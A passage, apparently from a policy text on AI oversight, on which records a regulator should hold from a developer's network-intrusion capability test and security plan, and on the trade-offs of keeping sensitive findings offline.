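| Test result | Model version, date, the score of seven out of 20 and the limit of five | That the model can break into networks, but not how |
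| Security finding | The plan's version, the conclusion and the date of the next check | That the regulator was satisfied |
| Fingerprints | One code each for the test records and the plan | Almost nothing |
| Developer's undertaking | A signed promise to keep both originals until a stated date | Names and dates |

Hackers who took over an official's computer through a support service or a tampered update would find these files but no working credential. Hackers who broke into a mailbox would find the appointments. A thief who stole a negative security finding would learn that the developer had a weakness, so the regulator should keep any such finding offline until the developer fixes the weakness.

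This arrangement makes some work harder. A specialist who doubts the score has to visit the developer to check it, and the regulator cannot easily compare several companies' security plans. If the regulator brings a case over the test, it will also need more evidence than a score, so it could collect the records of the seven successful break-ins and keep them on a stand-alone computer until the case ends. The developer would still have the records of the other 13 attempts for its defence.
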